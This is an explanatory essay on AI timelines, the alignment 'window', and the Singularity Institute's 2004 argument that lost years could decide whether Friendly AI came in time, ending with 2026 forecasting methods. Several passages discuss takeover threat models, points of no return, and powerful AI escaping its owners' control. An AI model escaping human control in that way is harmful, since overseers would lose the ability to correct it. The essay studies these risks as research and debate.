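# AI Timelines and Urgency: The Argument That a Delay of Years Could Decide Whether Alignment Is Solved in Time

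## What is meant by a timeline, a window and a delay

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the intellectual work that people can do. Timelines matter to people who fear that very capable AI could go badly, because the date affects how long anyone has to prepare. In 2004, while asking for donations, supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, argued that smarter-than-human AI was roughly thirty years away and that losing several of those years could decide how it turned out. More than twenty years later, people use similar reasoning to support proposals to hold AI back, although the institute's founders set out in 2000 to speed it up.

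### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

The institute took its name from an idea of the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He chose the word "singularity" because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. Emerson (2004), in the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, defined it more plainly as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. That definition covers several routes, including genetic engineering, brain-computer links, and scanning and emulating a brain. The institute worked on AI because it expected AI to come first and thought a small organisation could do more in that field.

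Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, according to an argument that predates Vinge's work. The statistician I. J. Good saw that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine good enough at it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, called the result an "explosion", and it is now usually called the intelligence explosion.

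Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly redesigns follow one another and how much each one adds. Suppose the first such machine needs two years to design its successor, the successor needs one year, and every later step takes half as long as the step before. The whole series then fits inside four years, however many steps it has, until some physical limit stops it. Now suppose that each redesign yields half the gain of the previous one, because the easy improvements went first. The total gain can then never reach twice the first step, so there is no explosion. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged both effects and expected the first to outweigh the second, partly because there might be plenty of spare hardware on which to run many fast copies of the new AI. The philosopher David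 Thorstad, a sceptic, notes that the hypothesis is ambitious because it requires growth in intelligence to accelerate, and to go on until machines are orders of magnitude ahead of their makers. The 2004 definition of the Singularity makes no claim about speed, so a person can accept the Singularity, doubt the explosion, and think that AGI and superintelligence may be decades apart.

### Alignment, Friendly AI and the institute

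A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. People need scarce resources to survive, as Yudkowsky and colleagues observed, and an AI might have other uses for those resources. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The institute's early name for the goal was Friendly AI, meaning a superhuman AI designed to be good for humanity, whose motives stay good while it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained that stability with a thought experiment in which Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone, refuses a pill that would make him want to. An AI that already wants the right things should likewise refuse changes that would make it want other things. The hard part is finding such an AI among all the possible designs. Alignment does not guarantee Friendliness, since an AI that faithfully served the dictator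 who built it would be aligned with its maker but far from Friendly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, its first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky saw alignment as a real problem, and the institute moved most of its research to it. By May 2004 it planned to build the world's first AGI itself, but only once it had proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity. The institute changed its name in 2013, after Singularity University had bought its annual conference and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

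### Timelines

A timeline in the full sense is a probability distribution that gives, for every future date, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. People usually quote only the median, the date by which that chance reaches one half, but timelines with the same median can differ greatly. The three timelines in this table all have a median of thirty years.

| Shape of the timeline | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years |
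|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year | 11% | 21% | 37% | 50% | 75% |
| No chance for five years, then the same chance every year | 0% | 13% | 34% | 50% | 78% |
| A bell curve with a standard deviation of five years | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | 50% | over 99.9% |

In the first row the yearly chance is about 2.3 per cent, and the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/30), which gives 21 per cent, or about one in five, for ten years. The second row allows for the objection that nobody in 2004 was about to build AGI by the following spring, and the chance of arrival within ten years is still about one in eight. Only the bell curve makes that chance negligible. A bell curve that narrow suits a tunnel, where the engineers know every step and disagree about the pace of digging, but not an invention that nobody yet knows how to make. Anyone who hears "thirty years"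 and plans on having thirty years is relying on something like that curve.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord's 80 per cent range is much wider, from 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution, and that most people should therefore hold neither short timelines nor long ones. Past forecasts give some support to this view, since the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

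A timeline also needs a milestone whose arrival people would agree on, and AGI often isn't one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes two people who use other standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with language models several years ago, while Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than today's models need.

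When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Even results on a single benchmark can be disputed. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. So a 2015 forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026 was right by Brockman's usage, several years too late by Agüera y Arcas's and too early by Bach's. In 2004 the institute's supporters were thinking of smarter-than-human intelligence, which is a higher bar than most of these usages set.

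### The window

The window is the time left in which alignment work can still change the outcome. It may end before or after AGI arrives.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the window can close before any takeover happens. The date that matters to him is the point of no return, the day on which people lose the ability to reduce the risk by much. In one of his examples, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing them down has become politically hopeless. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, and has left public debate too tribal for any government to take the risk seriously. An AI design can also become too entrenched to change. Suppose AGI is ten years off, and in year six the leading companies settle on a design that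 is very hard to align, while governments build their armies and tax offices around it. Even good alignment research in year eight may then change nothing, in which case the window was six years long. Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years, so a window may not have a clear end date.

The window can also outlast the arrival of AGI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, divides the time before launch into Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause before deployment at scale. Safety researchers have to work on theory and weaker precursors in Phase 1, but in Phase 2 they can study the real system and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then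 diminishing returns. If AGI is ten years away and its makers pause for eighteen months, the window is eleven and a half years long, and the pause may be its most productive part.

Bostrom's extra months are available only if the leading developer has enough of a lead to wait, or if someone can make the other developers wait too. In Kokotajlo's remaining example, a laboratory has finished an AGI but not deployed it, as in Bostrom's Phase 2, but nobody knows how to align it and other groups will soon have their own. There is no time to convince those groups of the danger, and Kokotajlo considers it already too late.

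Slow adoption may also give some time. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. Those years count towards the window if the danger grows with the number of offices that run on AI, but matter little if it comes from one very capable system inside one company.

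### Two kinds of delay

Suppose that AGI is twelve years away and that one researcher could work out a sound alignment method in ten. If the researcher loses three years to other work, perhaps because a grant fell through, only nine years of the window are left for alignment, and the method arrives a year too late. This is a safety delay, a postponement of alignment work while AI development continues. An AI delay would occur if the company that would have built AGI postponed its training by three years while the researcher kept working. AGI would then arrive in year fifteen, five years after the method was ready.

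So a safety delay shortens the window left for alignment work, while an AI delay lengthens it. "A delay of three years could decide everything" is true of both, so it can be a reason to hurry the safety work or to hold back the AI. An AI delay brings its full benefit only if alignment work continues in the meantime. If the company's pause leaves the researcher without new models to test, or without a salary, three extra years yield less than three years of progress. And if a rival company does not pause, the date moves back towards year twelve.

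People have drawn opposite policies from the thought that time is short. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and on that view an AI delay is the danger. The AI Futures Project instead proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The Singularity Institute's position in 2004 was somewhere between the two. It planned to build the AI itself and had promised to wait for the theory, so any slowness in its alignment research would have held up its own machine by the same amount. A safety delay was dangerous only because other builders had not promised to wait.

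### Urgency, importance and confidence

A problem is urgent when the same effort does more good now than later, and important when the stakes are high. Confidence about a date depends on how narrow a timeline the evidence supports. Discussions of AI often combine the three, but each can occur without the others. Buying tickets for a village concert is urgent if they may sell out any day, even though the stakes are low and nobody knows which day it will be. Everyone can predict that the next leap day falls on 29 February 2028, but hardly anyone needs to prepare for it. If someone in 2004 thought that superintelligence would settle humanity's fate, had no idea whether it would take ten years or three hundred, and believed that nobody could do useful alignment work before seeing the actual design, they would have considered the problem extremely important but had no reason to give money that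 year instead of saving it.

The belief that early work is useless has some merit. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, so they proposed concentrating at first on work whose benefits compound, such as starting research programmes that others could extend. The problem was urgent in 2004 if early alignment research does compound in this way, but much less urgent, however high the stakes, if that research mostly goes out of date when the real designs appear.

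An uncertain timeline can still justify starting safety work early. In 2010 the same group wrote that nobody could be very sure human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but nobody could rule out unforeseen advances either, so safety plans should allow for AI in the medium term. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls it a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. A one-in-five chance that human-level AI will arrive in ten years is enough reason to start work that takes ten years, if the stakes are high and starting early helps.

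Certainty about when AGI will arrive can make alignment research less urgent. If AGI were certain to arrive in a week and no alignment method existed, more research would almost certainly change nothing, because the window would already have closed. If AGI were certain to arrive in two hundred years and the research took twenty, the research could wait. But if AGI were certain to arrive in forty years and the research took forty, the research would have to begin now.

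## The 2004 argument: thirty years left and none to lose

In 2004 nobody knew whether alignment would take ten years of research or forty, and supporters of the Singularity Institute thought it unsafe to wait and find out. They argued about it on SL4, a mailing list where friends and critics of the institute discussed the Singularity, often while discussing more ordinary matters, such as one researcher's salary or his lack of a doctorate. No single message discussed here contains the whole argument, which comes in parts from several people who did not always agree.

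### Where the thirty years came from

The figure of thirty years appears in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky sent to SL4 in December 2004. He did not offer it as his own forecast. He complained that people seem to have "only a limited supply of daring". He wrote that an AI academic who has used it all up suggesting that human-level AI is possible within thirty years has none left to consider that transhuman intelligence might come within twenty, or that an AI might begin to improve itself within ten.

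Yudkowsky had once expected the Singularity much sooner than that. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) defended an expected date of 2008, with a range up to 2020, and called 2025 ridiculously late. A correspondent recalled that he had earlier said 2035, and then 2025. He gave several reasons for moving the date earlier. He now believed that he could design the AI himself, to run on a cluster of ordinary computers, instead of waiting for humanity to pool its computing power. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power a human-level mind needs by three or four orders of magnitude, because he thought the brain uses so many neurons at once mainly to make up for how slow each one is. Nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual molecules, had moved faster than he expected. He had also begun to ask a different question, which was when he would need to do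 something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity.

That last reason is not evidence about AI. Someone who must be home for a parcel due between nine and five has to be there by nine, even though one o'clock is a better guess for when it will arrive. So the date someone plans for can be much earlier than the date they would bet on.

By the institute's standards, then, thirty years was a cautious figure. A supporter who used it to appeal for money was conceding much of the sceptics' case about dates and claiming that the institute needed the money anyway.

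### One salary

The institute's grants in 2002, 2003 and 2004 went to Yudkowsky for work on AI, according to *SIAI—An Examination*, a later review of its accounts. When the institute appealed for research funds, it was in practice asking largely for money to pay his salary.

Yudkowsky's salary had been in doubt since November 2002, when his co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins ran into money troubles and had to stop funding his research fellowship. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) put the fellowship at $24,000 a year, but guessed that he would need about $32,000 to live as before because the couple had also given him free housing. Another donor had paid for four more months. After that he would live on his savings, and then look for a job that left him enough energy for some of the work. He said he would consider that a failure, because nobody could realistically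 do the work part-time. He did not expect much from large foundations, which take many months to decide and whose committee members, he thought, are afraid of looking foolish to one another.

Eighteen months later the institute was still raising money for the same post. In its May 2004 bulletin, Emerson, the new executive director, announced a matching scheme. Major donors would first pledge a total of $10,000, then match other people's gifts for ninety days, raising up to $20,000 in all. So far one donor, Jason Joachim, had pledged $2,000. All the money was for what Emerson called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. At the old rate of $24,000 a year, the full $20,000 would have paid him for ten months.

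Emerson also listed the donors for March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Michael Wilson and an anonymous donor gave $200 each, and five regular donors gave $280 a month between them, three of them $10 each. The total was about $9,000 in two months, more than three-quarters of it from Evans. On a budget this small, one person's decision about giving could determine whether the institute's alignment research went on full-time.

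Emerson reported that the institute's design for a "seed AI", a program that starts out simple and improves itself, was "close to completion". Two people, including Yudkowsky, had joined the development team, and finding more was a top priority. The theory of how to make the AI Friendly still needed much work, and the institute's rule of waiting for proof covered any project with a major existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential). Readers had only the institute's word for how close the design was, and the institute never built it. But if the claim was true, the design was ahead of the safety theory even in the organisation that cared most about safety, and another group in the same position without the rule could have started building.

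Emerson gave no date for the Singularity and no deadline for the theory. The only thing he called urgent was a website criticising Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which had to be ready before the film *I, Robot* opened in July.

### What a lost year would be lost to

The warning about lost years is clearest in a dispute over whether Yudkowsky should get a degree. When he asked for support, Finney (2002), in *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, advised him to go to university because a degree would give him credibility and make it easier to raise money. Finney realised this might look like a detour to someone who expected the Singularity in 2008, but he had never found that date credible.

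Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, replied that a doctorate was not worth four or eight years and doubted that it would persuade anybody. Eric Drexler, the pioneer of nanotechnology, had earned a doctorate and played by the rules, but as far as Yudkowsky could tell it had not helped him, because people who had done no calculations kept mocking nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought his own critics would ask for experimental proof next. He then asked Finney to imagine that new developments in 2008 suddenly made it likely that tremendous computing power would be available in 2010, so that the world needed a complete theory of Friendly AI at once. In that case, he asked, "Can I have those six years back?"

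The question has force even if Finney was right about 2008. Yudkowsky needed only some chance of a sudden advance, because nobody can recover the lost years after it happens. But his example depends heavily on its dates. A six-year doctorate takes up three-quarters of the eight years between 2002 and 2010. It would take up only a fifth of thirty years, leaving twenty-four in which the degree, and the money and colleagues that came with it, might make up for the time spent.

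Anders Sandberg, another participant, feared that Yudkowsky would work in isolation for decades and then read in the newspaper that somebody in the academic mainstream had succeeded with the same idea. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The nature of academia*, answered that he did not mind being left out of the history books but did mind if someone built an unFriendly AI first. He was considering writing one journal paper, which he estimated would take a couple of months away from Friendly AI and the institute. Sandberg had also argued that researchers who read a paper criticise it and extend it in directions its author had no time for, in which case publishing could speed up the research. Yudkowsky thought this was a nice ideal but did not see it happening in practice.

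The dispute came back in October 2004, in an SL4 thread called "SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow". One participant thought that Yudkowsky's lack of a doctorate practically ruled out the academic route. Medina (2004) disagreed in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*. Many respected journals review papers without knowing who wrote them, and the physicist Freeman Dyson had made his career without a doctorate. If the missing degree did become a problem, Yudkowsky could get one, and the stipend that doctoral students receive might even leave him better placed to do his research than he was already. He could avoid two years of coursework by studying outside the United States, and a few universities, such as the University of Technology in Sydney, award doctorates for work the candidate has already published.

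Medina gave no date for the Singularity and did not discuss the consequences of a delay, but his suggestions would make the delay much shorter. Yudkowsky had counted a doctorate as four to eight years lost. If a university paid him to do research he was going to do anyway, he might lose only a few months to paperwork, and the institute would not have to pay his salary. Medina did not say which university would take a student with no earlier degree who wanted to work on Friendly AI, and that may have been the real obstacle. Still, anyone arguing that the lost years could be decisive should first check whether a doctorate would take that much time away from the research.

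### Why Friendly AI had to come first

Yudkowsky's December message replied to Justin Corwin, who had written an essay on the economic impact of AI with investors in mind. Corwin expected AI to advance through a series of plateaus, starting at about the level of a simple animal. For a while it would do jobs too general for ordinary software but not complex enough to need a person, and this would be the time to make money from it, before the wider upheaval.

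Yudkowsky thought Corwin had left out the main possibility, that an AI might improve itself. If AI got better only as fast as people built faster computers, there could be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". But that decade would never happen if an AI less intelligent than a person became able to usefully rewrite itself, or if it first absorbed the internet, or earned a billion dollars and the company's directors bought it a new supercomputer. Anyone who planned to work on safety during that decade might therefore never get the chance.

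Yudkowsky wrote that the survival of humane life mattered most, and that it depended on someone building a Friendly AI before someone else put together a self-improving AI that was not Friendly. He thought both were difficult but Friendly AI was harder. He had once hoped to try promising algorithms and see what worked, but to build a Friendly AI he would have to use only algorithms he understood, fit them all into one complete theory, and not let the AI change itself in ways that would only probably turn out well.

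Elsewhere in the message he gave a reason to doubt this ranking. When Corwin said that a few people with no money could not solve AI, Yudkowsky objected that nobody can say how difficult a problem is without knowing exactly how to solve it. By that standard he could not say how difficult Friendly AI was either. He could safely have made the weaker claim that Friendly AI is at least as hard as AI, since anyone able to build a Friendly AI can build an AI. But the urgency depends on how long the extra work would take, and the weaker claim leaves open whether that is three months or a hundred years.

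In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Michael Wilson (2004) gave a reason to think that the passage of time would help careless AI developers more than careful ones. He pointed to genetic algorithms, programs that produce many variations on a design, keep the best and vary them again. With enough computing power, a programmer can use them to get results without understanding how the results work. So as computers become faster, building a dangerous AI takes less skill, and eventually "hopeful fools" could destroy the world from a basement or a university office. People trying to build a Friendly AI could not use the same method, because Wilson expected that breeding a general AI this way would hopelessly break its safety system. Emerson had advertised a page on the institute's website with a similar message, that Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is bad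 for Friendly AI research.

In *Re: AI timeframes*, J. Andrew Rogers (2004) doubted that anyone would keep control of AI, whatever their strategy. Rogers compared AI to money, which has no value unless its owner uses it. A stronger AI is worth more, but it is also cheap to build by the standards of advanced technology and fairly easy to steal, so anyone who makes good use of one soon has competitors. An owner who keeps the AI secret and under tight control gets overtaken by someone more aggressive. Strengthening it as fast as possible may keep the owner ahead, but the AI soon becomes too strong for anyone to control.

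If he was right, the institute's rule against starting early made it likely to be overtaken. But he was discussing whether an owner can keep control of a powerful AI, whereas a Friendly AI was supposed to remain safe even when nobody could control it, because it would aim for what was good for people. A group could let its machine grow at any speed once it had finished the theory of Friendly AI, but with the theory only half finished, it would face Rogers's choice like everyone else. So competition makes it more important to finish the theory early, and also makes a careful group less likely to get the extra time it needs.

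Yudkowsky also answered the worry about theft, writing in December that an AI built for one purpose would be hard to turn to another, just as someone who stole Tolkien's manuscript could not flip a switch and give *The Lord of the Rings* a different hero. He admitted that the thieves might still blow up the world.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, these exchanges give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

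1. Smarter-than-human AI is decades away at most.
2. Alignment is harder than AI, and it will not come by default.
3. The first such AI and a working alignment method may arrive close together.
4. Work done now can change the date on which the alignment method is ready.
5. So years lost now may be decisive, and money and people should come now.

If AI is "decades" away, researchers have limited time to recover from delays. If it were three centuries away, they could make up for a fellowship that lapsed in 2004 long before the loss mattered.

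The case for funding alignment depends on the claim that alignment will not come by default. In the December message, Yudkowsky recalled once believing that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent. Someone who still believed that would see no point in an alignment fund and might want AI to arrive as soon as possible. Donors would also be unnecessary if companies could not build a working AI without alignment, because the companies would pay for it themselves.

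Even if alignment is difficult, a few years may not decide whether it is solved in time. Suppose that AI is thirty years away and that alignment research loses three years. If the research takes fifteen years, the method is still ready twelve years early. If it takes sixty, AI comes first either way. The loss changes the outcome only if the research takes between twenty-seven and thirty years, which is why the argument includes a premise that alignment and AI would arrive close together. If every length up to sixty years were equally likely, the chance of this would be one in twenty. People who think alignment is vastly harder than AI should put the chance lower, unless alignment has a long head start, because they should expect AI to arrive decades before alignment is solved. None of the 2004 messages discussed here offers evidence that the two dates were close. But nobody could rule it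 out, and with human survival at stake, a small chance might be enough to justify urgency.

A three-year delay can decide the outcome only if an unfinished method is worth very little. Yudkowsky held something like this view. He told Corwin that being the best project counts for nothing, because a project has to be adequate. If nine-tenths of a method gave nine-tenths of the safety, each lost year would reduce safety somewhat, but no particular year would decide the outcome.

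The argument is a reason to donate because it claims that present work can change when alignment is solved. In 2004 a donation supported the research unusually directly, since about $24,000 could keep the institute's main researcher at work for another year. It was much less clear whether his theory would be of any use when real AI designs appeared, and donors had to take that on trust. To justify giving at once, they also had to believe that a larger gift later could not buy the same progress. Yudkowsky's question about the six years suggests why he would have agreed: the theory needed years of thought, and a later gift could not make that work start any sooner.

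Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions is valid only if the conditions are independent. Four independent premises with a 70 per cent chance each have a 24 per cent chance of all being true. In the same December message, Yudkowsky warned against one form of the mistake of treating linked events as independent, using the example of a coin that may be biased to land heads nine times in ten. He imagined someone arguing that the first toss will probably be heads only if the coin is biased, which is uncertain, and then raising the same doubt about the next two tosses, until three heads in a row seem extremely unlikely. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be biased or fair. Each toss then has a 70 per cent chance of heads, and multiplying the chances for three tosses gives 34 per cent. The true chance is 43 per cent, because a coin that is biased on the first toss is biased on all of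 them.

The same can be true of the premises. Someone who discovered that AIs can improve themselves while still less intelligent than people would become more confident both that smarter-than-human AI was near and that there would be no slow decade for making it safe. The chance that all four premises hold may therefore be higher than multiplying their probabilities suggests. But it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely premise, which is probably the claim that AI and alignment will arrive close together.

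### Which delay they feared

The phrase "Years lost now may be decisive" leaves unclear which kind of delay is meant. Yudkowsky had earlier feared delays in developing AI, but within a few years, by the end of 2004, he feared delays in making it safe.

Yudkowsky had been in a hurry since at least 1996. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded an exchange to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In it, Tim Freeman disputed that the interim goal should be to reach the Singularity as soon as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he continued to revise in 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and wanted a superhuman intelligence powerful enough to prevent catastrophe before nanotechnological war could kill everyone. He set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, as the probable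 deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely date for AI. He wrote that he could not count on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020.

A message of July 1999, *Re: IA vs. AI*, gives similar reasons for not waiting. The alternative was for everyone to become superhuman together by uploading their minds to computers. The writer expected nanotechnology to become possible in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, but thought ordinary people would have to wait until 2060 to be uploaded. Keeping everyone together would therefore mean preventing nanotechnological war for 45 years, stopping people from writing an AI for 40, and keeping dictators from uploading themselves for 20. The writer thought this no more feasible than ending all war and all drug use.

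Yudkowsky's 1999 plan also contains an early version of the case for giving money quickly. He thought that an institute with a couple of dozen staff could probably reach the Singularity given unlimited time, but he wanted a stronger one because time was probably short. The plan envisioned a nanotechnological war, which never came. To speed things up further, he proposed an open-source design that volunteers worldwide could improve, and around it an industry of companies selling AI tools to programmers. Soon after the institute opened in 2000, he decided that a small private team might manage without the industry. In 1999 he had seen competition among many companies to improve AI as a way to win, but by 2004 he was afraid that one of them would get there first. He still worried about lost time, but he no longer expected superintelligence to be kind, so he no longer wanted just any AI to arrive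 early.

In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson reprinted the institute's older advice that those who want to accelerate the Singularity should accelerate AI, and those who want to protect its integrity should work on Friendly AI. The two aims are compatible if "the Singularity" means a friendly one, which is how Atkins (2000) had interpreted Yudkowsky's use of the term in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a later LessWrong post, made the related point to the AI researcher Shane Legg that if you will launch an AGI only when you know it is Friendly, you can't get there faster by skipping the work on Friendliness.

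The difference between the two delays could matter a great deal to a donor choosing between projects. In December 2004, a week before Yudkowsky's reply to Corwin, Ben Goertzel asked SL4 for help with another AI project, Novamente. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, wrote that paying for the work out of small consulting fees was "massively too sluggish". A gift to Novamente would have improved humanity's chances of beating nanotechnology under the reasoning of 1999, but under that of late 2004 it would have shortened the time left for alignment, unless Goertzel's team already knew how to make its AI Friendly.

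## How soon: the forecasts of 2004 and of 2026

The 2004 argument fails at its first premise if smarter-than-human AI was centuries away. At the time, AI programs showed no steady trend to extend to human level, so people who wanted a date usually extended the trend in computers instead.

### What thirty years rested on

Vinge based his 1993 forecast of "within thirty years" largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for thirty years. *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated how much hardware a mind needs. Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do similar work on images, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about a hundred trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach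 that speed in the 2020s.

After that, a forecaster only had to count doublings. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months, it doubles twenty times in thirty years and grows about a millionfold. So anyone who thought affordable computers were a million times too weak would predict a wait of thirty years. But a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by five years. When Yudkowsky cut his own estimate by three or four orders of magnitude, that brought the date forward by fifteen to twenty years, about the gap between his older date of 2025 and his newer one of 2008.

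A computer as fast as a brain would still need a program, and no curve showed how long that would take to write. Wilson thought enough computing power would let people breed the program without understanding it, and Yudkowsky thought he could design one himself. Both views were judgements, and a forecaster could reach almost any date by choosing between them.

### The record of such dates

Yudkowsky's expected date of 2008 passed, and so did 2020, the end of his range. He later explained that he had arrived at a range like that by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outwards until a date beyond them no longer seemed likely. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name.

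*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, that the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. If forecasters were learning when human-level AI will arrive, that interval should shrink as the date approaches. An interval that stays the same for decades suggests that people are choosing dates that feel distant but still within their careers. The sample is also biased, since people who expect AI in three hundred years seldom publish a date.

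Armstrong and Sotala also tested the writer Kevin Kelly's suspicion that people predict the Singularity will arrive shortly before their own deaths, and found no support for it. Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

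The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that the usual dates were far too early. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity by about 2045. Aaronson's main reason was that researchers still could not answer much easier questions that had to come first. His own field had perfectly stated problems that nobody had any idea how to solve, and he had learned to hedge when asked how long a solution would take. He had also worked on AI, including football-playing robots, and had seen exciting progress that was still a very long way from a human mind. If forced to guess, he expected many more centuries or millennia of work, though he allowed for surprises.

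Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He said powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, when they were five years off, and that Moore's Law can't predict when a fundamental breakthrough will happen. This is a good reply to "centuries or millennia", but it applies equally to "thirty years" if that figure is based on Moore's Law. Aaronson's main reason is also a better argument for giving no date than for giving a remote one. Both men's arguments lead to a very wide timeline, with some chance of AI within a decade and some chance of none for a century or more.

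### How the AI Futures Project makes a forecast

Forecasters in 2026 can measure AI systems directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a later update, reports that they have doubled roughly every three and a half months among more recent models, which is about tenfold a year.

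The AI Futures Project used this trend to forecast when AI will reach a milestone it calls the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecaster has to guess how long a task such an AI could handle, and how reliably. If the best model can reliably do one-hour tasks, and an Automated Coder must manage tasks of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, getting there would take twelve and a half doublings, or nearly six years at 5.5 months each. If one working year is enough and a doubling takes four months, it would take under four years.

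The full model converts the finishing line into "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms, and then projects how fast companies can add chips and staff, rather than simply extending the line. It also includes feedback, in which AIs that write code speed up research on algorithms and better algorithms make better AIs. Those AIs may eventually choose promising experiments as well as run them. This feedback has little effect at first, but it largely determines how quickly superintelligence follows once coding is fully automated.

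In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that the method had huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. So in August they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assumed the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

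This method also depends on a quantity that is hard to measure, the current uplift. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put it at 4. With Kokotajlo's other guesses unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 today gives an Automated Coder in about 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives one in about 13. So people who agree about the trend can make forecasts 20 months apart because they disagree about how useful AI is now.

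A third method, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, gave Kokotajlo much the same date as the other two. This agreement made him somewhat more confident, but he had picked the inputs for all three, and the group conceded that its existing views might have unconsciously influenced its choices.

### Five forecasts in twenty months

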